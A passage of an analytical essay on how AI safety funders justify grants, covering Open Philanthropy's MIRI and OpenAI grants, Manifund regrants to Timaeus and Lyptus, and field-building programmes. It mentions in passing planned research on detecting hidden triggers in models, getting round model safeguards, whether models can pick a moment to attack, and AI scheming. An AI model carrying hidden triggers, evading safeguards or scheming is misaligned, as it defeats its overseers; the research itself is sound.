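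MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, the lukewarm reviews can't be used to tell good work from bad, though Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to this kind of review. But the same process also produced one admiring review, so MIRI's prediction only partly excuses the lukewarm ones.

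Open Philanthropy had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It turned that down because of its doubts about the research and recommended $500,000. Staff gave several reasons for paying anything at all:

- They distrusted their own assessment. Christiano had thought about these topics for longest and tended to be the most optimistic adviser.
- MIRI would bring more technical people into a tiny field, along with an unusually pessimistic view of how hard safety would be.
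- MIRI had begun a second research programme closer to ordinary machine learning, which might turn out better.
- MIRI had written in depth about how to give AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention. Advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that this deserved some reward.
- The review had taken up a lot of MIRI's senior staff time, and part of the grant compensated them for it.

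Open Philanthropy's low opinion of MIRI's technical agenda affected the size of MIRI's grant more than whether it got one. Staff thought there was a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and they picked the one that best signalled that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. Readers can follow that choice more easily than the technical verdict, because Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of the three finished papers but not the detailed reasoning behind that verdict.

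A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, it was not far short of the figure Open Philanthropy had refused. The main new evidence was a single very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, by a researcher regarded as outstanding in the machine-learning field. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given the balance of the advisers' opinions, but staff now found it much more plausible that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They had also made other AI grants by then, and worried less that a big one would look like an outsized endorsement. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

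In 2016 staff expected to stop funding the research within two or three years unless they saw a stronger case for it. One enthusiastic reviewer seems to have given them a strong enough case to continue.

### Timaeus and the "big if true" argument

Manifund's regrantors took a similar chance in late 2023, with less money and no panel. Four of them gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who later founded the research group Timaeus. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the most, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the rest.

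The grant paid for six months of work on *developmental interpretability*. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside an AI model, often by examining it after training. Hoogland's team wanted to watch the internal structure form during training. A model may learn in sudden steps, much as cooling water stays liquid and then freezes. The team suspected that new internal structures appear at these steps, which they called phase transitions. They drew the idea from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

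Their proposal on Manifund makes a nearly complete technical case. They would take models whose internal structure other researchers had already partly mapped, use several measurements to look for transitions during training, and examine the model at each transition. Then they would compare what they found with the structures known from the finished model. If transitions turned out to be rare, or unrelated to those structures, that would count strongly against the idea. But the team set no threshold for giving up, and wrote that they expected to confirm that the approach was viable. They also accepted that the work might speed up AI capabilities, but declined to describe how.

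Jesse Richardson picked this as one of Manifund's best grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. Richardson, a new member of Manifund's staff, admitted being poorly placed to judge whether the research would succeed and relied on signs a non-specialist can assess. The idea was novel and "big if true", meaning probably wrong in its strong form but important if right, and the team had thought it through in detail.

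That last argument is an expected-value calculation. If the chance of success is 5 per cent, a grant of $143,200 breaks even when success is worth about $2.9 million, and a real advance in alignment would surely be worth more. Open Philanthropy's "nontrivial chance" argument for MIRI has the same form. The test is weak because anyone can pass it by promising a large enough benefit. On paper, a project with a 0.1 per cent chance of success looks much like one with a 5 per cent chance, so a funder needs some other way to tell them apart.

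Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, so he knew things about Hoogland's ability that no proposal contained. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting. Donors can learn from public sources that Hubinger is a good researcher, but they can use what he knows about other people only by giving him a budget.

Timaeus later raised much more, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks that money would probably have come anyway. Hoogland gives Manifund more credit, saying that the early grant let the team start months sooner and that the public comments let other funders see who backed the work and why. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that this played a significant role in the later funding. A grateful recipient may overrate such help, and the team had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund when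 it posted its proposal on Manifund.

Timaeus reported after four months that its research had greatly reduced its main doubts, including whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. By the end of 2024 it had extended its techniques to models with billions of parameters. Richardson concludes that the agenda has proved worth pursuing, which the six months were meant to test, though whether it makes AI systems safer is a separate and harder question.

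The group's later history is a reason not to read too much into plans. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026) covers a second Manifund project, for which the group sought $670,000 and raised $80,680. It had proposed four studies. It never built the promised detector for hidden triggers in models or began the study of a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A third study fed into a different paper. Only the fourth, on models' preference for simple solutions, led to a publication on roughly the planned subject and to continuing research. The group attributed this to the funding shortfall and to priorities that changed during the research. Timaeus still went on to found Resolution in 2026 with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, and Resolution received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant.

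### Trust in place of a technical judgement

In April 2026 Joel Becker gave $150,000 to a group that had not yet decided what to research. Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* (2026) asked for money to keep three people together for two months while they made plans. The group listed some favourite ideas but warned that these might very likely not reflect its eventual work.

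Becker works at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Sean Peters, the founder of Lyptus, had applied METR's method to hacking, with ten security professionals as the human comparison. Becker thought the study was competent. He found its time estimates reasonable, which he said was less common than one might think, and thought the write-up didn't overclaim. He thought its main fault was that the newest models would probably solve all of its tasks, so the test couldn't be used to compare them. He wanted much harder tasks and more use of AI labour, though after talking to a colleague he no longer insisted that the harder tasks be about hacking.

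This technical judgement is about a finished paper. Becker based his case for the unplanned research on his view of Peters, whom he ranked "among the very most competent people building on top of METR work". He also complained that Peters kept asking for too little and suggested that the conversation start at $500,000, though he was not yet ready to back that sum himself.

Becker had reasoned the same way before. Manifund's *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons* page shows an earlier grant of $41,000, which he described as "a bet on Sean". Peters had planned two studies. The first, on whether AI models can recognise a good moment to attack, never became a finished product. The second became the hacking paper. Somebody who funded Peters for the first study would have been disappointed, but Becker admired the hacking paper and funded him again.

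Two of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants relied even more on trust. Anand Srinivasan received $30,000 to develop a framework for proving what a particular AI system can and can't represent internally. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended him, gave the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can't form a plan to seize power because it can only "think" about board patterns and future moves. The example explains the goal and why someone would want it, but not how such a proof would work for a more general system or what would count as failure. Zhu left it to MIRI's researchers to assess the quality of the work. His stated reasons for the grant were that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to Srinivasan. He gave nearly identical reasons for two other $30,000 grants in that round. The count includes all three as technical,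 in line with Zhu's claim, but the only evidence he offered was his own impression.

Oliver Habryka wrote that he would not have recommended Alex Turner's grant for research on side effects, or at least not so much money, if other alignment researchers he trusted hadn't endorsed Turner's work. Without their endorsements, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches. Hubinger reasoned similarly about another regrant on Manifund. He was normally sceptical of alignment research by people working alone, but this applicant had a solid track record and someone Hubinger trusted had recommended the grant.

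There are good reasons for this approach. Early research has no results to judge, and the histories of Timaeus and Lyptus suggest that reviewers who assessed a plan in detail would often be assessing work that never happens. Thorough review also takes a lot of time. Dewey's 100 hours made sense when Open Philanthropy was weighing $3 million, but would be far too many for a $30,000 stipend. Even after those hours and the outside reviews, Open Philanthropy remained unsure. A specialist who has worked with the applicant may know more after an afternoon's thought. When it launched the programme, Manifund argued that donors faced many opaque research organisations and would do better to delegate to people they trusted. The public comments also let outsiders judge the regrantors.

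One objection to relying on trust is that it favours insiders, and the managers' own words support this. Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house, while admitting that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence. He relied instead on his own impression, the impressions of other people he had spoken to, and a strong endorsement from the researcher who wanted to work with Flexman. Srinivasan had co-founded a company with Zhu. Both managers disclosed these ties, which lets readers discount the praise but does not help an equally able applicant who has never met a fund manager.

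Habryka stated this preference explicitly in another 2019 writeup, for the strategy researcher Tegan McCaslin. He argued that it is easier to find a new role for someone who has already shown skill and trustworthiness than to start with a stranger, who would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. This is sensible for a single grant, but applying it to every grant keeps the field's membership largely unchanged.

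The objection is weaker when trust rests on public work. Turner reviewed mathematics textbooks and posted his early ideas on LessWrong, where anyone could read them. Peters was a software engineer in Australia who entered the field by replicating METR's method, and METR's staff could check the result. But outsiders cannot examine the private impression behind the Flexman grant. Funders also hardly ever write about the people they turn down, so nobody can count the capable strangers this way of choosing has missed.

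### When other funders will not pay

A funding gap concerns the availability of money rather than the project itself, so citing one is neither a direct nor an indirect claim of impact. A gap can make a good project a good grant, but it can't make up for a bad project. It can even be a warning sign, because funders who declined the project may have noticed a problem with it.

Neel Nanda addressed this worry when he funded the blogging fellowship. He wrote on Manifund that there was no adverse selection in funding it, because other funders had just overlooked it. He meant the risk that projects still looking for money are the ones that better-informed funders have rejected, which is lower for a project that nobody considered.

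Other regrantors have named a specific obstacle. Becker explained that the newsletter ChinaTalk was short of money because philanthropists were scared to fund work on China, partly for lack of expertise and partly for political reasons. Adam Gleave noted that SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. These gaps are the most convincing because other funders stay away for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work.

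Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven, raised $135,000 from four regrantors in Manifund's 2025 cycle. Two of them cited both its merit and a funding gap. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000, thought Lightcone was great and had a harder time than most raising money from "the usual suspects". Thomas Larsen, who gave $10,000, called it hugely impactful and said it couldn't get money from many of the usual places. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, even though he had meant to spend it on individuals who study scheming by AI systems. Alexandra Bates gave $50,000 because she valued Lightcone's projects and wanted more events and better public discussion of AI safety.

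A funding gap can outweigh a funder's opinion of the organisation. In April 2019 Habryka described MIRI as one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future and recommended only $50,000, because its finances were solid. In the same round he had serious doubts about the Center for Applied Rationality, whose founding staff had all left, and recommended $150,000. The centre had held no fundraiser the previous autumn, and he feared that it would otherwise have to let much of its staff go. (His own project, LessWrong, received operational support from the centre, as he disclosed.)

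Habryka wasn't sure this was right. He suspected a few projects do far more good than the rest. If the best organisation produces 10 units of good per dollar and an average one produces 1, an extra dollar to the best could do half as much good once its main needs are covered and still do five times as much as the average organisation's first dollar. That would mean funders should keep giving to the best and worry less about gaps. But Habryka also noted that he couldn't reliably tell which projects were best, that spreading money around teaches funders more, and that too much money can lead an organisation to hire badly and lose focus. He ended the writeup confused about whether MIRI should have received more money.

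In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, Zvi Mowshowitz prioritised gaps left by other funders, giving less weight to METR and MIRI because others could fund them. This is a reasonable way for one recommender among many to stretch a limited budget, but if everyone does it, an organisation with many admirers can go short because each expects another to pay. Austin Chen of Manifund, in a comment within Richardson's review, recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which everybody thought the two organisations were obviously good but it wasn't clear who should spend their budget on them.

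Manifund's criteria for a good regrant mostly concern gaps left by other funders. It looks for early projects that need money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and cases where a regrantor has special expertise. Richardson applied these criteria to six past grants.

| Project | From regrantors | Who gave it | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Hubinger and three others | Good: first money for a new group |
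| ChinaTalk | $37,000 | Becker and Hubinger | Good: filled a hole that other donors left |
| A 2024 review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Nanda and Kidd | Good: small, quick, and drew in other donors |
| Epoch AI, a new test for AI models | $200,000 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Poor fit: confidential plan, well-funded recipient |
| AI Safety & Society, a publishing platform | $250,000 | Dan Hendrycks | Poor fit: the regrantor runs the organisation behind it |
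| SaferAI | $100,000 | Gleave | Poor fit: perhaps growing too fast |

The three good grants together cost less than the Epoch grant alone. Richardson called these opinions low-confidence, and Manifund was raising money for the programme when it published them. Some of the people involved disagree. Nanda was less keen on the research review than Richardson was. Hendrycks objected to his grant's inclusion because the platform had launched only a couple of weeks earlier. Gleave still supports SaferAI, which he thinks is one of very few policy groups in the European Union to have gained any traction. Richardson in effect replies that a funding gap matters only where money is the main thing missing, and that SaferAI's leaders also seemed to lack the experience for the growth they planned.

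Chen stressed that the poor fits were not necessarily bad grants, only ones that other funders could have made just as well. They tended to be grants of $100,000 or more from a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor to an established recipient with plenty of money. He didn't treat this pattern as a rule. A year later he approved Becker's grant to Lyptus, which was above that sum and came from Becker alone, as the kind of fast, expert-led grant that regranting does best. Unlike the recipients in the pattern, however, Lyptus was new and had run out of money, and Peters had paid for part of its first study himself.

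## Field-building as a reason for funding

A field-building reason also assumes a shortage, though usually not of money. A funder might believe that AI safety has too few good researchers, or too few organisations for them to work in, and that the grant will add some. The argument has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *The field lacks some input*, such as researchers, founders or an up-to-date guide to who is working on what. Jobs that employers can't fill would be evidence of a shortage of people.
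2. *The grant supplies input that the field would otherwise have gone without.* To show this, a funder has to estimate what the same people would have done with no grant, ideally by following similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.
3. *The extra input later becomes useful work.* Somebody has to keep track of the participants for years and judge what they produce.

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $41,000 to AI Safety Camp, a research retreat for 25 to 30 newcomers. If the grant covered the whole cost and five participants later took jobs in AI safety, the camp would appear to have cost $8,200 per researcher, which is very cheap. But if four of the five would have entered the field anyway, the camp added one researcher for $41,000. If that person has an even chance of doing anything useful, the cost per useful researcher is $82,000. An outsider who counts former participants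 in safety jobs can't tell these cases apart, because the count is five in each.

Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, had none of these numbers. He had little evidence about the previous two camps and thought they might not have produced much good work, partly because participants seemed to get too little mentoring. After signing off, he learned that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event with some of the same organisers. He recommended the grant because the camp was cheap, Europe offered newcomers few alternatives, and the organisers planned to bring in experienced researchers. But he wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more thoroughly.

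Funders justify grants for individual training with the same argument, applied to one person. In April 2019, Habryka recommended $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. It was probably the recommendation he was least confident about that month. He favoured it partly because Lummis could also organise events for a small safety community in Montreal.

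### Recruits from videos and workshops

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI alignment. Habryka said that many people explained the problem in writing, but Miles was the only one he knew of who had worked seriously at getting better at video. Miles wanted to convince technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with hard open problems and jobs. Habryka liked that Miles presented AI safety as computer science, kept it out of politics, and aimed at future researchers instead of the largest possible audience.

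Habryka's evidence for the later steps was mainly view counts. Miles's own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the larger channel Computerphile often passed 100,000. When Habryka explained a $60,000 renewal in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, the average on Miles's own channel seemed to have grown fivefold. Habryka wrote, without giving a calculation, that it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15 per cent of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through that channel.

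Habryka also considered whether faster growth might make the field worse, a possibility the three steps leave out. Rapid growth could make researchers harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas, or attract people without the background to contribute. He put the chance that growth was currently harmful at 5 per cent or more. He accepted the risk partly because he trusted Miles to change course if growth proved harmful.

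In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch tried to replace such guesses with a formula. He multiplied a channel's views by video length and the share that people watched, then by ratings of how valuable the audience is, how well the message gets across, and how closely it matches the message the donor wants to spread. Dividing the result by cost gives "quality-adjusted" viewer minutes per dollar.

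Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos had 31.6 million minutes of viewing and a total cost of $1 million over ten years, or about 32 minutes per dollar before the ratings. He then rated Miles's audience at 12, where an average person counts as 1. That could raise the result to about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar, so the rating affects it far more than any plausible error in the view count. He based the rating on conversations in which nearly everyone named Miles first among AI safety YouTubers, and a few said they worked in the field at least partly because of him.

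Another video maker on the list objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest. The same critic found errors in Abramovitch's data and calculated that his own short videos had earned 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. The formula is useful for comparing channels once the data are right. It is little help with the second step, because people who credit Miles with their careers can't know whether something else would have drawn them in a year later.

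The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) received an emergency grant of $150,000 in April 2019 because of a gap in its finances, but Habryka also argued that its workshops had done good. He thought they had brought people into closer contact with others working on catastrophic risks, and had made some participants, many of whom already worked on those risks, much more effective. He also thought they had spread habits of careful argument. These habits had mattered for AI safety, in his view, because the early arguments for AI risk were hard to test by experiment and so needed an audience used to judging arguments by reasoning alone.

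When CFAR applied again that summer, it described recruitment as its most legible form of impact and probably its most important. It reported that 27 per cent of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. It also listed 24 graduates who later decided to work on AI safety, 16 of them at MIRI. To show that talent was scarce, it noted that leaders in effective altruism had for two years named finding talented employees as their top bottleneck.

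Few applications to the fund covered the argument so fully, but the second step is still weak. People already worried about AI were probably more likely both to attend a CFAR workshop and to go to the conference. CFAR estimated how much it had influenced each graduate's decision, but put the estimates in a confidential part of the application. Two thirds of the listed graduates also worked at MIRI, which ran recruitment workshops jointly with CFAR, so the list is better evidence of a route into one organisation than of a route into the field.

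Habryka recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, which a private donor paid rather than the fund. He was satisfied with CFAR's recruitment record but spent most of his explanation on whether he trusted its leaders to plan well. He worried that organisations which pursue an easily understood measure of success start choosing work that looks good to donors. He thought CFAR had mostly avoided this, but that doing so had made it very hard to evaluate.

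Open Philanthropy asked CFAR for firmer evidence. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, it explained that it had recommended $1,035,000 over two years in 2016 mainly because it believed the workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. For a later grant, it said it would judge CFAR primarily on whether it provided adequate evidence of improved careers. The main interest was the same for a further $375,000 in February 2020, according to *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Both funders valued CFAR for the people it brought in, but only Open Philanthropy made evidence of improved careers a condition of success.

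### Who would have joined anyway

Apart Research (2025) built its whole programme around turning newcomers into researchers. They start at a weekend research event, the best projects go on to a four-week course, and some participants then join a three-to-six-month fellowship aimed at producing a publishable paper. Apart counted more than 3,500 participants at its weekend events, over 100 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers. Its funding was due to run out in June 2025, and it asked for $954,800 on Manifund to cover the next twelve months.

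Four regrantors gave Apart about $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. In his one sentence on Manifund, Ngo argued that a culture of hands-on experimentation was "probably the best way to do AI safety outreach" and that Apart had built one very well. This is a claim about method, with some praise for the team. Ngo didn't say what the field lacked or what Apart's earlier participants had gone on to do, though he may have thought both were obvious from the proposal.

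Gavin Leech, a researcher who gave about $5,000, listed what he wanted from this kind of project in a comment on Manifund. He was satisfied that Apart's leaders understood the technical side, were friendly and thought clearly, did real experiments, sought outside feedback, and handled a lot of people. The only item he marked as doubtful was whether experts in machine learning, safety or governance supported the work. That item is the closest to the third step, since established researchers are the most likely to hire Apart's graduates or build on their papers. Leech found the value of openness and friendliness hard to estimate but was sure it wasn't small.

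Apart Research also had to explain how a donor could know that a participant who later got a research job at Oxford wouldn't have found something just as good without Apart. It replied that a paper is often critical to the careers of the people Apart serves, and that without its help they are less likely to turn a weekend project into a paper fit for a top venue. Fellows had reported that their job interviews were mostly about their Apart projects.

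The interviews show that employers took an interest in the projects, but not that the candidates would have failed without them. Apart Research's selection process makes this harder to establish. In a later appeal, Apart described its programme as a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit, which concentrates support on the most promising participants, who are also the most likely to succeed by themselves. But Apart also has thousands of former participants who stopped at an earlier stage. It could produce better evidence than almost anyone else in the field by comparing its weakest fellows with the strongest applicants it turned away.

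Individual stories can help when they are specific about the difference the programme made. Apart described an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR largely because of a weekend event the two organisations had run together. AI Safety Camp quoted a former participant, Ariel Gil, who guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. It is more believable that a programme brought a career forward by a year than that the career would never have happened without it, but the extra year is also worth much less. A funder who credits a programme with the entire career of every participant will overestimate its effect many times over.

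Outsiders can't easily make this correction. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up what the fund's early recipients went on to do, using only public information, partly because involving other people would have cost much more. A search like this can turn up a paper or a new employer, but not the job someone would otherwise have taken.

### A guide to the field

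Funding information costs less than funding people, and its effects are even harder to trace. In 2023, Gavin Leech and a collaborator, working unpaid, summarised every active AI safety project they could find, including its aims, staff and funding. *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (Leech, 2024) asked for money to update that summary. A basic update would take 80 hours and cost $8,000. For $13,000 the team would check details more carefully, and for $17,000 it would also add academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

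Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd provided the $9,000 that came from regrantors. Nanda thought that such collections help newcomers mainly by listing the areas worth considering, with links. Leech had persuaded him that the old version still had enough readers to be worth maintaining, but he was "not super convinced that a ton has changed since 2023". He therefore paid for the cheapest version, expecting commenters to catch most errors, and did not object to others paying for more.

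Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy heard of Leech's project through a Manifund post, agreed that it was a valuable reference for newcomers, and arranged another $5,000. He added that it would have qualified for Open Philanthropy's open call for projects that build the field's capacity. The call covered training, events, groups and media, and Putz worried that applicants didn't realise how broad it was. Private donors gave $12,000 more, bringing the total to about $26,000, well above the highest amount Leech had requested.

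The update came out in December 2024. According to Jesse Richardson, it got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the first edition, but Richardson would still have supported the grant knowing this. Richardson had wanted to contribute to AI safety in 2022 but did not know where to start, and could easily imagine using the review. The team dropped the policymakers' report after comments from funders and kept the surplus for the 2025 edition. Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers chose a project because of the review, though a proper study might have cost more than the $9,000 grant.

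Nanda hesitated over the first step, since a new guide supplies something the field lacks only to the extent that the old one is out of date. Leech, by then a regrantor himself, addressed this point in his Manifund comment when he paid in full for a later edition. He called the review an important "onboarding / sensemaking resource" and listed four developments that year that justified a new one, including a revival of theoretical research. He also explained that AI-written versions had categorized the field poorly. Leech disclosed that he had run the earlier editions, and neither he nor his company took any of the money.

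### Disagreement about what is scarce

Zvi Mowshowitz challenged the first step most directly, as a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. He decided to strongly mark down "anything meta or any form of talent funnel", where "meta" work is work meant to help other work. This was his biggest decision about which kinds of project to favour. He made it because the field was short of money and time, and because other recommenders would probably favour such projects anyway.

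To illustrate the first reason, suppose donors can pay for 100 researchers and 120 capable people want the jobs. Training ten more people would still leave 100 at work. Employers would have a slightly better choice of candidates, but funding another salary would do more. The second reason is that training takes time to produce results, and Zvi thought that AI systems more capable than people might arrive soon.

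Zvi did not apply the second ground evenly. In the same round, Zvi still placed a high value on theoretical research that might take many years, because it was unclear how much time was left. That uncertainty is an equally good reason to keep training people. The guess about other recommenders is also doubtful, because organisations that mainly do field-building received only 13 per cent of the money for AI in the fund's next round. If the 2024 panel had similar preferences, the projects that Zvi left to others may have been underfunded.

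The discount applied even to a programme Zvi admired. In November 2025, Zvi called AI Safety Camp the gold standard of its type by all accounts, then wrote, "If I was going to back [a talent funnel], I'd start here." AI Safety Camp put the quotation at the top of an appeal for donations. Zvi thought highly of how the camp carries out the second and third steps, but still doubted that the field needed more of what the camp supplies.

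EA Funds also played down training when it launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, but it made the opposite assumption about money. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what American donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going to AI itself. If so, the field will run short of good projects to fund. EA Funds argued that there were already plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for developing people, but much less help for anyone starting an organisation that could employ them.

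On this view, the field is short of founders, and a funder can increase their number by making it easier to start an organisation. Someone with a safe job has to weigh it against months of uncertain fundraising, and EA Funds wrote that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs. It wanted to start immediately because new organisations need time to grow before the large donations arrive. Kidd had already included start-up incubators and new non-profits in a 2025 list of AI safety projects on Manifund.

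This is still a field-building argument, except that the missing input is organisations, and its later steps are no better supported than those of the argument for training programmes. EA Funds gave no figures for how many people had abandoned a promising organisation because they lacked $25,000. It said it expected most of its grants to achieve little and a few great successes to justify the rest. Training people and starting organisations also overlap more than the argument suggests. Jesse Hoogland went through the MATS training programme before he founded Timaeus, and Apart counts founders among its former fellows.

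EA Funds was raising money for a fund that makes small early grants, so its diagnosis also supported its fundraising. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) predicts a different shortage, of capacity to decide where the new money should go, and recommends regranting as the remedy. CFAR, which recruited people, had cited a shortage of talented employees. Each may well have been right, and people do choose work they think is needed. But a claim about scarcity is more convincing from someone with nothing to gain by it, and of these claims only Zvi's clearly comes from such a person.

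Field-building therefore seems to work best as a reason for funding when it addresses a shortage that the evaluator already sees. Habryka paid for a camp he had serious doubts about because he saw few openings in Europe, while Zvi held back from one with an excellent reputation because money looked scarcer than people. Ngo's grant to Apart fits this pattern less well, since he named no shortage. The same results could have made a programme look like a priority in 2019 but a low priority in 2024. In 2026 it could have looked like a priority again if it could show that its graduates start organisations.

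## Credibility, influence and policy relevance as reasons for funding

Funders can count the people a training programme has trained, but they often have no similar measure for grants meant to build reputation, access or political influence. They also tend to conflate three different claims when making these grants. The example of the invented student with the lie detector can show how the claims differ.

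- *Respectability*: her paper wins a prize at a leading conference, and professors who used to dismiss AI safety let their own students work on it. Success is a change in how outsiders treat the field. Anyone can check whether the change happened by counting papers, professors and job advertisements, but it is much harder to show that the grant caused it.
- *Relationships*: an AI company asks her, or her funder, for regular advice. Success means that the company does something it otherwise wouldn't have done. Only the people in the meetings can check this, and they have reasons to be discreet and to think well of their own contribution.
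- *Informing a decision*: a regulator reads her results and requires companies to use the tool. Success means that a particular official decided something differently. If the new rule cites her paper, anyone can see the connection. Usually, though, the official has read twenty other things and couldn't say which of them mattered.

In the count of reasons, credibility covers respectability and relationships, while policy covers decisions. One can occur without the other, as when an official enjoys the student's briefings for years but never acts on them.

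### The seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, at $10 million a year for three years. That was 60 times what it had given MIRI the year before. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges" on its partnership with OpenAI.

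It gave its reasons in this order:

1. A few organisations in industry employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. Open Philanthropy thought they would probably be essential for giving safety researchers somewhere good to work, for making safety work more legitimate, and for shaping policy discussions if such AI came soon.
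2. Close involvement with one of them would increase the amount of safety work both inside it and elsewhere.
3. Open Philanthropy would learn more about AI research, get to know leading researchers, and be in a better position to promote its own ideas.
4. OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values but had started from different assumptions, so the two could have useful arguments.

Open Philanthropy's writeup of its OpenAI grant makes all three claims, but the relationship comes first because it was supposed to lead to the other two. Open Philanthropy defended the size of the grant in the same way, and was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. It also thought that nobody could plan well ten years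 ahead, so it preferred being able to respond to events over funding any single line of research.

The plan for judging the grant was better than most. Open Philanthropy would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and after three years whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for good or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help. But changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking also counted under the first question, and such changes are easy to find after three years of weekly visits. The people who made the grant would also answer these questions themselves.

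Open Philanthropy also disclosed close ties to OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI as one of the two leading candidates for a partnership. The grant was meant to buy a relationship, so existing friendships were an advantage, and Open Philanthropy said it expected them to help. But such friendships also make it harder for anyone involved to conclude that the relationship isn't worth $30 million.

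Open Philanthropy's writeup of the OpenAI grant has no section on risks, though many of its writeups from that period do. It did mention that distributing AI widely, which OpenAI had at first emphasised, might turn out to be dangerous, and that it would not be surprised by further disagreements. It also noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research, but didn't mention that the grant might speed up this work or make it look safer than it was.

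Critics raised that possibility at once. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI presented ordinary work on AI capabilities as a path to safe superintelligence, and so drew attention and money away from groups like MIRI that worked on the actual problem. On this view, a grant meant to make safety work respectable inside an AI company can also make the company respectable among people who worry about safety.

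Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. That ended whatever influence the original $30 million had bought through the board.

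It is not clear how much influence Karnofsky had on OpenAI's board. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is generally hard to establish what a board would have done without one of its members. This is thin support for a grant that depended on the partnership, though it is about as much evidence as one would expect a useful director to leave.

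The grant's possible harm is no easier to trace. The same commenter saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have needed new money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance each time of a spectacular model. On those numbers, a laboratory that can afford 100 draws has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and the $30 million grant raises that to 73 per cent. A laboratory that can afford 1,000 draws is almost certain to succeed anyway, so the grant makes almost no difference. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on whether OpenAI could have drawn on those pledges. Someone replied that the analogy was bad because investors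 also pay for a good story and for smaller milestones.

### Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal

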